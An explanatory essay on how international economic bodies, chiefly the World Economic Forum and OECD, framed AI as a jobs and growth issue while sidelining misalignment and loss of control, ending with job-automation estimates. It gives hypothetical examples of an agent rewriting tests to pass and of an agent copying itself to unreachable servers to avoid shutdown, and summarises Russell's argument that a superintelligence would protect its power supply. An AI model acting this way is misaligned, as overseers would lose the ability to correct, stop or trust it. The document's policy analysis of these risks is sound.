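# How international economic institutions framed AI, and which risks that framing left out

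## The institutions, their powers, and how to tell when a risk enters an agenda

In about 2015, the organisations through which governments coordinate economic policy began to publish, meet and make agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). They include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7 and G20, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements. The World Economic Forum, a private foundation, worked alongside them. For much of the next decade, their officials and authors treated AI mainly as an economic matter. They asked how many jobs it would change, how much it would add to productivity and what skills workers would need, and they often listed it as one new technology among many. Meanwhile, some AI researchers were warning that people might build capable systems with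 the wrong goals and then be unable to stop them.

The Forum printed a warning about superhuman AI with misdirected goals as early as January 2015, so ignorance alone cannot explain why the economic bodies left this risk out. The two remaining questions are what the economic treatment of AI left out and for how long, and whether governments would otherwise have been better prepared. The second question is much harder because any answer depends on a guess about what governments would have done with different advice.

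### Eight bodies and the limits of their powers

The World Economic Forum, best known for its January meeting in Davos, brings company executives together with ministers, academics and campaigners. It has no member governments. Switzerland formally recognised it in January 2015 as an "International Institution for Public-Private Cooperation" (World Economic Forum, 2015), but that status gives it no authority over states or firms. The Forum works through 11 centres, a calendar of meetings and flagship reports, according to its *Our Institutional Framework*.

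The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them rich, whose ambassadors sit on a governing Council. China and India are not members but take part as "Key Partners", according to the OECD's *Members and partners*. OECD staff produce statistics, country reviews and standards, and supply analysis to the G7 and G20, so the organisation's wording often reaches beyond its members. The Council can adopt two main kinds of legal act. By the OECD's own account, a Decision legally binds every member that does not abstain, while a Recommendation is a non-binding political commitment to try to do what it sets out. Even a Decision carries no penalties. Instituto Talanoa, in *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a policy brief on what OECD membership might mean for Brazil, noted that the organisation has no hard enforcement mechanism and relies on peer pressure and published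 comparisons.

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union attending. The G20 includes 19 countries, among them China, India and Russia, plus the European Union and the African Union. According to *What Does the G20 Do?*, a briefing from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, G20 members account for 85 percent of world output and about two-thirds of the world's people. Neither group has a permanent secretariat, and a different country chairs each group every year. According to the G20, its chair puts together the agenda in consultation with the other members, with help from the previous and next chairs. The priority given to a subject can therefore change with the chair. The G20 also decides by consensus, so one unwilling government can hold up a sentence in a G20 statement.

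G20 agreements do not have the force of international law, but they can still have practical results. CFR credits the group's summits with creating the Financial Stability Board in 2009 and with the 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax.

The IMF, with 191 member countries, lends to governments in financial crisis, assesses members' economies and trains officials. It says it can lend about $1 trillion. The World Bank lends to developing countries for specific anti-poverty projects, which the IMF does not do, according to The Balance, a personal-finance website. IMF loans require governments to follow policy programmes, which is probably the closest any of the eight bodies comes to compelling governments to act. But these programmes apply only to governments that need the money, and they concern matters such as budgets and exchange rates. The United States and China, home to most of the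 leading AI developers, do not borrow from the IMF.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and from Hong Kong, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland, along with international standard-setters. It has no treaty basis and describes itself as a coordinating body whose policies are not legally binding. Its members have the authority to carry out agreed policies at home, but that authority covers banks, insurers and markets, not AI laboratories. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, belongs to 63 central banks. It provides them with banking services, publishes research and hosts the committees in which supervisors negotiate common rules for banks.

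None of these bodies can compel a government to regulate AI, or a company to test a model, disclose an accident or switch a system off. Nearly everything they produce on AI is soft law (agreed principles, codes and declarations without legal force), numbers or advice. Their influence comes from shaping which problems officials notice and which remedies officials think of first, so the way they describe AI matters.

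### Framing

The standard account of this kind of influence comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that framing "essentially involves selection and salience". A writer selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular reading of it. A full frame defines a problem, identifies a cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy, though a text may do only some of these.

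Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same choice in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it. The two versions differed only in whether they described the people who would be saved or the people who would die. Entman concluded that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes.

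Economic framing here means treating AI chiefly as a source of growth, productivity and changes in employment, for governments to manage with investment, skills policy and light regulation. Reports on the future of work are full of sentences like this invented one: "AI will displace many workers whose skills are out of date, so governments must invest in retraining to make sure that everyone shares in the gains." The problem is displacement, and the cause is a gap between technology and skills. The judgement is that AI brings gains and that sharing them unequally would be unfair, and the remedy is public spending on training. All of this may be true, but a minister who reads only sentences like it has no occasion to ask whether an AI system will do what its owner wants, who should check, or what happens if it doesn't, and retraining would not solve those problems.

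Two of Entman's cautions apply to international reports. First, finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, since readers also have their own beliefs. Second, he distinguished between including scattered facts that conflict with the dominant frame and challenging that frame, so a report can contain a paragraph on catastrophe and still leave nearly every reader thinking about jobs.

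### What scholars have found about AI policy

In *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, Ulnicane (2022) examined 49 documents on AI issued between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks in the European Union and the United States. The documents emphasised growth and competitiveness, and also promised that AI would help cure disease and slow climate change. They seldom addressed whether these economic and social aims might conflict. They also tended to present regulation as a danger to competitiveness, with the European Commission as the main exception. Citing earlier historical work, Ulnicane noted that the OECD had helped spread the growth-centred view of technology policy around the world long before it was applied to AI.

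This fits the idea that economics crowded out other concerns, but does not prove it. Ulnicane chose the two frames in advance and asked what purpose the documents gave for AI, which does not measure how much they discussed danger. The same research programme also found much discussion of risk. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, described policymakers offering governance as a way to settle public controversy over AI. Their later chapter, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, listed balancing benefits and risks among the common policy frames, along with revolution and global race.

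After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Ulnicane's complaint became almost the reverse. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2025) studied the G7's Hiroshima process on generative AI, a set of OECD reports and the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Governance fix for generative AI?*, Ulnicane's summary of that research for a political science association, argued that these initiatives concentrated on risks, setting existential dangers against immediate ones, and neglected the technology's purpose and the public's part in shaping it. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) likewise found that the British government changed its approach in response to the framing of AI as a threat. Any claim that international bodies saw AI only as an economic matter must therefore specify the period, and it looks doubtful for the G7 and the OECD after 2022.

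### Agents, misalignment and loss of control

An AI agent, or agentic AI, is a system that plans and carries out a multi-step task using tools, with limited human direction. For example, a chatbot answers a question about flights with text, while an agent with a budget and a payment card searches for flights, compares them, books one and pays for it.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a coding agent asked to repair software so that it passes its tests might rewrite the tests instead. This differs from a malfunction because the agent works competently towards the wrong goal.

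Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a company might try to shut down an agent and discover that the agent has copied itself to rented servers that no employee can reach. Misalignment can cause this, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that an ordinary malfunction could too, if people had already given the system enough access and permissions.

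Definitions of "loss of control" disagree about how bad things must get before the phrase applies. In their review of the literature, Stix and colleagues found that the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, uses it only for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader, covering any system that pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend, which would include the agent that rewrote the tests.

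Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, and that fall below the economic threshold American agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on scales of severity and persistence, using economic impact as a stand-in for both, and cautioned that the boundaries are not exact. The scheme is still useful for reading official documents, because an official who writes "loss of control" may mean anything from an easily contained incident to human extinction.

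"Loss of control" also has older meanings. Stix and colleagues found that cybersecurity specialists use the phrase for unauthorised access to personal data, and aviation authorities use it for an aircraft that departs from its intended flight path. A search for the phrase in a financial regulator's reports may well return passages about stolen customer records.

### From a mention to a mechanism

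To say when a risk entered an institution's agenda, one needs a rule for what counts as entering. A simple scale has four steps:

1. Mention: the institution prints something about the risk.
2. Workstream: it gives the subject staff and a programme.
3. Agreed text: governments adopt words on it.
4. Mechanism: somebody collects information or checks conduct.

This is a working convention that no scholar has validated. Its main use is to keep readers from mistaking a mention for something more.

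A hypothetical Council for Trade and Skills publishes a 120-page report on the future of work. On page 87, a box by an outside academic discusses AI systems that might resist being switched off. The report's dozen recommendations are all about training and broadband. No one on the Council's staff works on this risk, ministers leave it out of their communiqué that summer, and the next year's report has a box on drones instead. A keyword search would show that the Council addressed loss of control in the first year, and its press office could truthfully claim to have warned the world, but no official has a new task as a result and no government has agreed to anything.

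Entman observed, however, that even a single appearance in an obscure part of a text can be highly salient if it fits what the reader already believes. A box on page 87 might have stood out to a minister who was already worried about runaway AI, but probably few labour and finance ministers were in the 2010s.

Comparing institutions on this scale requires some care. The steps need not come in order. The G20, for example, has no staff of its own, so a determined host can get a sentence into a leaders' declaration with no programme behind it. The Forum has no member governments to adopt a text, so the lack of one doesn't show how interested it is in a subject. Even the last step, a mechanism, doesn't guarantee much, because a voluntary questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves would count as one.

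## The World Economic Forum: the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Global Risks Reports

Each January, shortly before the Davos meeting, the World Economic Forum publishes a report on the dangers it thinks leaders should have in mind. The tenth edition, *Global Risks 2015* (2015), covers three subjects at greater length: the use of economic policy as a weapon between states, the rapid growth of cities in developing countries, and emerging technologies. The technology chapter has boxes on synthetic biology (building organisms from standard pieces of DNA), gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and AI.

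### One page on misaligned AI

The AI box fills a single page. The Forum mentioned recent successes, such as an IBM computer beating the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and cited a survey of leading AI scientists, who expected human-level AI in the second half of this century, if not sooner, and machines substantially smarter than people some years or decades after that. Productivity and living standards could rise enormously if people handled the transition well, but mishandling it could be catastrophic.

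The Forum drew on Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's leading textbook. He saw the core problem as "one of aligning AI goals with human goals", not the Hollywood version in which a machine becomes conscious and malicious. In the scenario the Forum described, engineers build a system smarter than themselves and give it goals that differ subtly from what they meant. The system uses every available resource to pursue those goals, and people may be no more able to stop it than chimpanzees are able to stop people. The Forum published this account of misalignment leading to loss of control almost eight years before ChatGPT was released.

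The next paragraph, the longest in the box, begins "In the nearer term, however". It raises the possibility that AI might replace workers faster than they could retrain, and that the unemployment might be permanent because AI might also be better at any new jobs. It also covers autonomous weapons, liability for driverless cars, and the trading software that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital in 2012. A busy reader would have come away thinking that AI posed several problems for the next few decades and one for the end of the century.

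The chapter's advice covers all three technologies together. The Forum said that regulating too early may smother a useful technology, while waiting may lead to irreversible consequences. It recommended flexible rules, conversations between regulators and researchers, and careful communication with the public. The chapter's best argument against waiting drew on the Forum's interview with Russell in November 2014. Countries had needed about 60 years to reach agreement on biological weapons and 80 years on chemical ones, so it was "never too early to start discussions". But the Forum did not say who should start discussing AI, or where.

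The survey behind the report gave AI even less prominence. The Forum asked almost 900 people to rate 28 risks for likelihood and impact. AI appeared only as one of four examples of a single risk, the "massive and widespread misuse of technologies", alongside 3D printing, geo-engineering and synthetic biology. That risk did not reach the top ten for either likelihood or impact. The word "misuse" also excluded Russell's problem, that a system competently pursuing a badly specified goal may do great harm without anybody misusing it.

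The warning reached people who could have passed it on to other international institutions. The report's advisory board included Rolf Alter of the OECD and Jonathan Ostry of the IMF, and both served again in 2017. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also noticed the box, and observed that the Forum was reinforcing the message of two of the centre's advisers, Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This is some evidence that the warning came from a small group of academics whom the Forum had consulted, rather than from the Forum's own programmes.

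### Schwab's revolution

The central theme of the Forum's Davos meeting in January 2016 was managing the risks and challenges of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a phrase that came from Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder and executive chairman. According to BRINK News' *Stepping Up to the Challenges of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), the theme persisted at the following year's meeting.

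*The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Schwab, 2016) counts three earlier industrial revolutions. Steam power and railways drove the first, from about 1760. Electricity and the assembly line made mass production possible in the second, and computers brought the third, from the 1960s. Schwab argued that the fourth began around the turn of this century and differed from the third in its speed, its breadth and its effect on entire systems of production and government. He considered it fundamentally different because it fused many technologies across the physical, digital and biological worlds.

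That argument gave AI a modest place. Schwab's opening list of breakthroughs covers AI, robotics, the internet of things, autonomous vehicles, 3D printing, nanotechnology, biotechnology, materials science, energy storage and quantum computing. In the World Economic Forum's *An interview with Professor Klaus Schwab on the theme of our meeting* (2016), published that June, the list was AI, quantum computing and neurotechnologies, "to name just a few". An author who thinks the combination of technologies matters most has little reason to ask whether one of them poses a danger the others don't.

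Schwab was particularly concerned about inequality. To show how digital firms create wealth with few workers, he compared the three biggest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three biggest in Silicon Valley in 2014. The two groups had almost the same revenues, about $250 billion. The Detroit companies employed 1.2 million people and had a market value of $36 billion, while the Silicon Valley companies employed 137,000 and had a market value of $1.09 trillion. Schwab concluded that most of the gains would go to innovators, investors and shareholders, and that many workers would see their incomes stagnate.

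Schwab also worried that the institutions needed to govern these changes were inadequate or missing, and that people might turn against the changes because the world lacked a "consistent, positive and common narrative" about them. The World Economic Forum's *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), a press release for the book, gave a similar list: organisations that fail to adapt, governments that fail to use and regulate new technology, new security problems, inequality and social fragmentation.

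Schwab discussed control in the sense that societies can choose how to use their inventions, whereas Russell was asking whether the people running a particular machine could turn it off. The book rejects the idea that technology is an outside force over which people have no control, and the press release describes the revolution as within "the control of all of us". A government might make all of Schwab's choices wisely, taxing the winners and retraining the losers, and still not know whether a machine's operators could turn it off.

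The older warning does appear briefly in the book's appendix, which describes 23 technological "shifts", each with a milestone and lists of good and bad effects. The thirteenth and fourteenth concern AI. The milestone for the thirteenth, on AI and decision-making, is the first AI system on a company's board of directors. Schwab's list of its negative effects includes job losses, unclear accountability, cybercrime, greater inequality and an "existential threat to humanity". He does not explain the last of these, so readers may not know how seriously to take it.

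The book mattered inside the Forum as well as outside it. Schwab wrote that it drew on the Forum's existing projects and provided a framework for its future activities, a role that no page in a risk report had.

### The 2017 report

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017), published in January, repeated Russell's argument at greater length in a chapter on AI. Two Forum staff members, Nicholas Davies and Thomas Philbeck, wrote that chapter and the one before it, which reported a special set of survey questions on 12 emerging technologies, ranging from 3D printing and blockchain to space technology and virtual reality. One of the 12 was "artificial intelligence and robotics", which the Forum described as the development of machines that can substitute for humans. A labour economist might define AI this way, and the definition draws attention to the workers whom the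 machines replace.

Respondents rated each technology on its benefits and its negative consequences. The averages across all 12 were 5.6 for benefits and 3.8 for negative consequences, which Davies and Philbeck took as a sign of broad optimism. According to an endnote, a score of 5.6 stands for a likelihood between 55 and 75 percent, and 3.8 for one between 25 and 45 percent. The scores therefore measure how probable respondents thought benefits and harms were, not how large they would be. Someone who thought that AI would almost certainly improve medical diagnosis but had a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation could honestly have given it a high score for benefits and a low score for harm.

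The averages also hide differences between the technologies. AI and robotics, biotechnologies and new computing technologies scored above average for both benefits and harms. Respondents named AI and robotics most often as the technology that would worsen economic, geopolitical and technological risks. When the Forum asked them to pick the three technologies that most needed better governance, more than 40 percent chose AI and robotics, and more than 40 percent chose biotechnologies. If respondents had picked at random, about 25 percent would have chosen each technology, so this is a clear preference, though well short of a consensus.

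Of the two front-runners, biotechnology had been a subject of international agreement since the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992, which 196 countries had ratified, whereas governments regulated AI only indirectly, through rules on data, safety standards for industrial robots and product certification for domestic ones. *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017), the World Economic Forum's press release for the report, stated that experts saw AI and robotics as having both the highest potential for negative consequences and the greatest need for better governance.

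In their chapter on AI, Davies and Philbeck separated existing systems, which solve particular problems, from a future artificial general intelligence with roughly human abilities. They wrote that some serious thinkers feared a superintelligence might pursue goals incompatible with human survival. They already saw milder versions of the problem in the stock-market "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015, which had shown that narrow systems could have effects nobody anticipated. Some experts wanted AI systems to run in a "sandbox", cut off from outside systems, but companies were already selling services that needed internet access. In hindsight, this is one of the report's more perceptive passages, because today's AI agents depend on that kind of access.

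Russell contributed a one-column box on what he called the value alignment problem, or the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell explained that people usually build an intelligent machine by giving it an objective and methods for achieving it. People are bad at stating objectives completely, so the machine may achieve them in a way its owners hate. The mathematician Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that people could switch off the power at strategic moments. Russell replied that a superintelligent machine would probably have taken steps to protect its power supply.

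Russell then sketched a possible solution:

1. Engineers give the machine the goal of achieving what people truly want, without telling it what that is.
2. The machine watches how people behave and treats their actions as evidence about what they want.
3. Because it remains uncertain, it avoids pursuing any one guess single-mindedly.
4. The same uncertainty may give it a reason to let people switch it off.

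The last step works because a person reaching for the switch gives the machine evidence that it has guessed wrong. Russell admitted that people are irrational, inconsistent and different from one another, which makes their behaviour a poor guide to their values. But he expected commerce to help. Nobody would buy a digital assistant that booked employees into $20,000-a-night hotel suites or a domestic robot that cooked the family cat, so companies would have reasons to work on the problem early.

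In the chapter's conclusion, Davies and Philbeck wrote that superintelligent systems "remain, for now, only a theoretical threat", and that AI itself was here to stay and might help to create a better future. The claim about superintelligence was true in January 2017, but it fits badly with their statement a page earlier that unforeseeable consequences or control problems might be beyond governance once they occurred. If so, preparation should happen while the threat is still theoretical. The only new institution the conclusion mentions is the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, IBM, Facebook and Amazon had set up to study ethical questions and improve public understanding.

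The New Economy's *Artificial intelligence could pose an 'existential threat'* put the most alarming passage of the Forum's 2015 report in its headline and said that AI needed more regulation because it risked spiralling out of human control. The Forum's own 2017 report described the earlier edition more mildly. The 2015 edition had warned of a machine that people cannot stop, but the 2017 report said it had highlighted "ethical dilemmas" in areas such as AI and biotechnology.

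### How the survey works

Journalists usually report the Global Risks Reports as a ranking, which the Forum bases on a survey. For the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it surveyed people in its own network between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302, excluding respondents who spent less than two minutes on the survey or answered only questions about themselves. Business supplied 38 percent of the sample, universities 24 percent, civil society 13 percent, and governments and international organisations 10 percent each. More than half of the respondents lived in Europe or North America, and about 6 percent in eastern Asia.

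In the main question of the Forum's risk survey, respondents rate the likely impact of each of 33 risks from 1 to 7, first over two years and then over ten. In the latest survey, 1,105 people rated at least one risk. The Forum takes a simple average of the scores for each risk and ranks the risks by that average. In a separate question, respondents choose the single risk they think is most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year.

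The ranking is decent evidence of what a well-connected group of people worry about. A minister at Davos can expect colleagues to have heard of a risk ranked fifth. Differences between the two-year and ten-year lists also give some indication of which dangers the group considers urgent and which it considers distant. But the ranking is not a forecast, and the respondents are not specialists in most of the 33 subjects they rate; a bank's risk officer, for example, rates ecosystem collapse.

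Averages are especially unhelpful for catastrophic risks. If 90 of 100 respondents give AI a score of 4 and the other ten, who study it, give it a 7, the average is 4.3. The average is also 4.3 if 70 people choose 4, 30 choose 5 and nobody is greatly alarmed. The published rank would be the same in both cases, although opinion is very different. Respondents asked about likely impact must also decide for themselves how to score a risk that is improbable but terrible.

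The ranking depends as much on the list of risks as on how respondents score them. Respondents can suggest a missing risk, but the ranking covers only those the Forum has already chosen and named. The Forum changes the list and the questions from time to time, so comparisons between editions published years apart are unreliable.

### From "misuse of technologies" to fifth place

AI became a separate item in the survey's list of global risks only in the 2024 edition. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), the Forum's staff split "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" from a broader item on frontier technologies, which kept quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering. That survey opened in September 2023, about nine months after the release of ChatGPT. The new item entered the ten-year ranking in sixth place, judging by the order in which the insurance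 news site ProgramBusiness listed the results. The question about crises in the coming year used a different list, which included AI-generated misinformation but not the failure or misbehaviour of an AI system.

| Edition | How AI appeared in the survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | One of four examples of "misuse of technologies" | Almost 900 | In neither top ten |
| 2017 | "AI and robotics", one of 12 technologies in a special set of questions | Almost 750 | Over 40 percent chose it as needing better governance |
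| 2024 | A separate item among 34 risks | 1,490 | Sixth over ten years |
| 2026 | A separate item among 33 risks | 1,302 | 30th over two years, fifth over ten years |

In the 2026 edition, AI ranked 30th among risks for the next two years and fifth for the next ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. When respondents chose the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, AI came eighth with 4 percent of the votes, far behind economic confrontation between states with 18 percent. Most respondents apparently expected AI to become a serious problem in the 2030s. But in a separate Forum survey that asked more than 11,000 executives about the next two years, AI was the top national risk in three countries, including Germany, and in the top five in 20.

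The item in fifth place, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", covers any negative consequence, intended or unintended, of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. A respondent who fears a rogue system gives the same answer as one who fears biased hiring software or the electricity use of data centres, so the ranking cannot show whether respondents have come to fear loss of control. The categories also overlap, since displacement by automation belongs to the item on unemployment, and fabricated content belongs to the item on misinformation, which has ranked above AI over both periods. The Forum has listed AI as a separate global risk since 2023, but it has not published a ranking of the danger that Russell described in its pages in 2015.

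### Loss of control in the 2026 report

The chapters are more informative than the rankings. *The Global Risks Report 2024* has a chapter called "AI in charge". The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) summarises that earlier work as having focused on market concentration, inequality between those who own AI and those who don't, and the use of AI in conflict. These topics concern which people are in charge, although the chapter's title suggests machines in control.

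The 2026 report's chapter on AI, "AI at large", has three parts. The first describes a world in which productivity and unemployment rise together, the second a loss of purpose among people who have lost their work to machines, and the third military accidents and escalation. The chapter's three opening summary points cover the same topics, and none mentions losing control of AI.

Near the end of the part on purpose, however, the Forum wrote, "The ultimate threat to societies is a loss of control to AI systems," and explained this in two short paragraphs. Even without a sudden leap in capability, it argued, AI agents and robots might gradually take over functions that people used to perform, until humans had little influence over the economy, culture or government. The more companies use AI agents to develop better AI agents, the greater the risk that the companies stop understanding how their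 systems work. Such automation could also speed up progress so much that regulators have no time to catch up.

In the 2015 warning, Russell's danger came from a system with the wrong goal, which resists correction. The 2026 danger comes mainly from delegation. People hand over one task after another, each for good reasons, and eventually can't take them back, even if no individual system misbehaves. This gradual account probably comes more easily to an organisation that thinks about economies, since it resembles other slow shifts of power, such as the decline of a region's industry. But it helps a government less when one company's model does something its developers have forbidden.

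The Forum gave the familiar advice that governments and businesses should pay for retraining, encourage new jobs and help the young, older workers and people in routine roles. It suggested monitoring labour markets and political trust as closely as regulators monitor finance, and called for a renewed social contract, better digital infrastructure and public education. The staff discussed safety only in the last paragraph. They warned that fragmented regulation could become a race to the bottom, and called for coordination on minimum standards of safety, transparency and ethical use, with cooperation similar to that on nuclear and biological weapons.

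The chapter gives this very large request only a few lines. It specifies target groups and instruments for retraining, but not which governments should meet about safety, what the minimum standard would be or who would check it. Entman's distinction between including a fact that conflicts with a frame and challenging the frame fits this chapter well, because the Forum named loss of control as the worst thing that could happen but devoted most of its advice to the labour market.

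### The Forum's programmes on AI

The Forum also worked on AI governance in these years, so its risk reports alone do not give a fair picture of the organisation. In 2017 it opened a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco, which became the hub of an international network. The centre, which took its organising idea from Schwab, brought companies and governments together to write practical guidance on new technologies, including AI. It worked with the British government on guidelines for public bodies that buy AI systems, and it produced a toolkit on AI for company boards. This work counts as a workstream on the scale from mention to mechanism, and it dealt with the responsible use of ordinary AI products.

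After ChatGPT's release, the Forum began work that was closer to Russell's concern. In June 2023 it launched the AI Governance Alliance, which says it unites industry, governments, academics and civil society to promote the responsible design and release of transparent and inclusive AI systems. One of the Alliance's original working groups, on safe systems and technologies, published the *Presidio AI Framework* in January 2024. The *Framework* advised companies to build safeguards into generative models early in development, when fixing a problem is cheaper. This safety advice was addressed to the right people, but following it is voluntary.

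The Forum began treating AI agents as a subject of their own in December 2024, when it and the consultancy Capgemini published *Navigating the AI Frontier*, a primer that traces agents from simple rule-following programs to systems built on large language models. *AI Agents in Action*, a second paper with Capgemini, followed in November 2025 and proposed that organisations classify and evaluate their agents, and supervise them more strictly as they gain autonomy and authority. It is written for companies and public bodies about to deploy an agent, which need to know, for example, what permissions to give an agent that makes purchases and when a person should approve its decisions. Whether a developer can keep control of its most capable model before anyone buys it is a separate question, and one that adopters can do little about.

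In January 2026 the subject reached the main programme at Davos. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run two of the leading AI companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, appeared together in a session called "The Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The Forum's staff had called superintelligence theoretical in 2017, and nine years later the Forum was hosting people who were trying to build general intelligence and expected to succeed. The session probably did more than any box in a report to make powerful people take the prospect seriously, but a panel doesn't produce a text for governments to carry out.

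### Why the early warnings led to so little

More than eight years passed between the 2015 box and the AI Governance Alliance. The simplest explanation is that the Forum's own definition excluded the danger. In 2015 it defined a global risk as something that could significantly harm several countries or industries within the next ten years, and it cited scientists who expected human-level AI after 2050, if not sooner. A reader who believed both statements would reasonably have given priority to nearer risks, such as water shortages. Russell's point that weapons treaties take decades was the right response to this reasoning, but the Forum placed it in a general discussion of regulation, two pages before the AI box.

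The yearly format made follow-up less likely. Each edition needs new themes, so the 2017 edition moved on to the health of Western democracy, pressure on civic groups, social protection and infrastructure networks. The staff don't have to return to the previous year's warning and ask what anyone has done about it. The Forum kept returning to jobs because it created a separate series for them, the Future of Jobs reports, but it had no equivalent series on whether developers could control their systems.

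The warnings also gave policymakers nothing specific to do. Russell offered a research programme, but it was for computer scientists. A labour minister could fund a training scheme the following year but had no obvious way to act on a concern about an objective function. Someone with more time might have suggested funding alignment research, hiring technical experts or asking AI companies to report on their tests. Instead, the 2015 and 2017 chapters made general remarks about agile governance that applied equally to glowing plants and driverless cars. Schwab's framework then made such remarks standard in the Forum's writing.

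A more cynical explanation is that the Forum depends on companies, and companies dislike regulation. This may be partly right. The 2015 and 2017 Global Risks Reports both warned that heavy early regulation could hold back useful technologies, although the 2017 report added that a lack of governance could deter investors. But the corporate partners on both editions were Marsh & McLennan and Zurich, which sell insurance and risk advice and have no obvious interest in playing dangers down. Those editions also contained the clearest accounts of misalignment. Any evidence that business influence explains the silence that followed would have to come from outside the risk reports.

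People involved in the reports have defended their record. A contributor writing in Scientific American's *The Future of Global Risk* pointed out that the Forum warned about the loss of privacy in 2006 and the rapid spread of misinformation in 2013, years before "post-truth" politics. The claim is fair, though the Forum gave its 2006 privacy scenario a likelihood of less than 1 percent. As with AI, the Forum warned early about both risks, and governments were unprepared.

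Some of the delay was reasonable. In 2015 and 2017 no AI system could carry out a long task on its own, while unemployment and inequality were already hurting people, so the Forum could sensibly have put most of its effort into those problems. Putting almost none into the risks of AI acting on its own is harder to defend. The Forum could have kept one specialist on the subject and included a few pages in every edition on what had changed since the last. This would have cost very little and given its members eight years of notes by 2023.

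## Counting jobs at risk, 2013 to 2026

The World Economic Forum has tracked one possible effect of AI, the loss and creation of jobs, in its Future of Jobs reports since January 2016. The OECD, the World Bank and the IMF have also made or commissioned estimates. The best-known figures range from 9 to 60 percent of jobs, but researchers counted different things to get them, so the methods matter as much as the results.

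### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked which American jobs computers could take over, in view of recent advances in machine learning and robotics. The two Oxford researchers started from O*NET, an American government database that describes the skills and tasks of each occupation. After merging some categories and dropping those with missing data, they had 702 occupations, which employed about 138 million people in 2010. They then went through five steps:

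1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. An occupation received a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.
2. They chose nine O*NET variables that describe abilities machines lacked, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others.
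3. They fitted a statistical model of how the nine variables were related to the labels.
4. They used the model to give each of the 702 occupations a probability of computerisation.
5. They added up the workers in every occupation that scored above 70 percent.

The high-risk occupations employed 47 percent of American workers. Another 19 percent worked in medium-risk occupations, and 33 percent in occupations that scored below 30 percent. Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to take over the high-risk jobs within "perhaps a decade or two".

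To check the model, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and used it to predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but this doesn't show that they were correct, because labels from a group that consistently overrated what machines could do would have been just as predictable.

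Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, because that would also depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, which they had left out of their estimate.

### The OECD's 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that employers automate tasks rather than whole occupations, and that two people with the same job title may do quite different tasks. The OECD's employment directorate commissioned the paper for its work on the future of work, though OECD working papers do not represent the organisation's official views.

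Their main source was the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which individual workers describe what they do. They gave each American in the survey the Frey and Osborne score for their occupation. The survey's job categories were too broad to identify a single occupation, so each person received several candidate scores. The economists then estimated how the scores varied with people's tasks, education, income and other characteristics. They gave more weight to the candidate scores that fitted best and repeated the estimate until the weights stopped changing. They used the result to predict a score for every worker in 21 countries, and counted the workers who scored at least 70 percent.

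Only 9 percent of American workers were at high risk of automation, the same as the average across the 21 countries. The share ranged from 6 percent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria. Workers tended to have lower risk scores if they had to cooperate with colleagues or influence other people, and higher scores if they spent their time exchanging information, selling or working with their hands.

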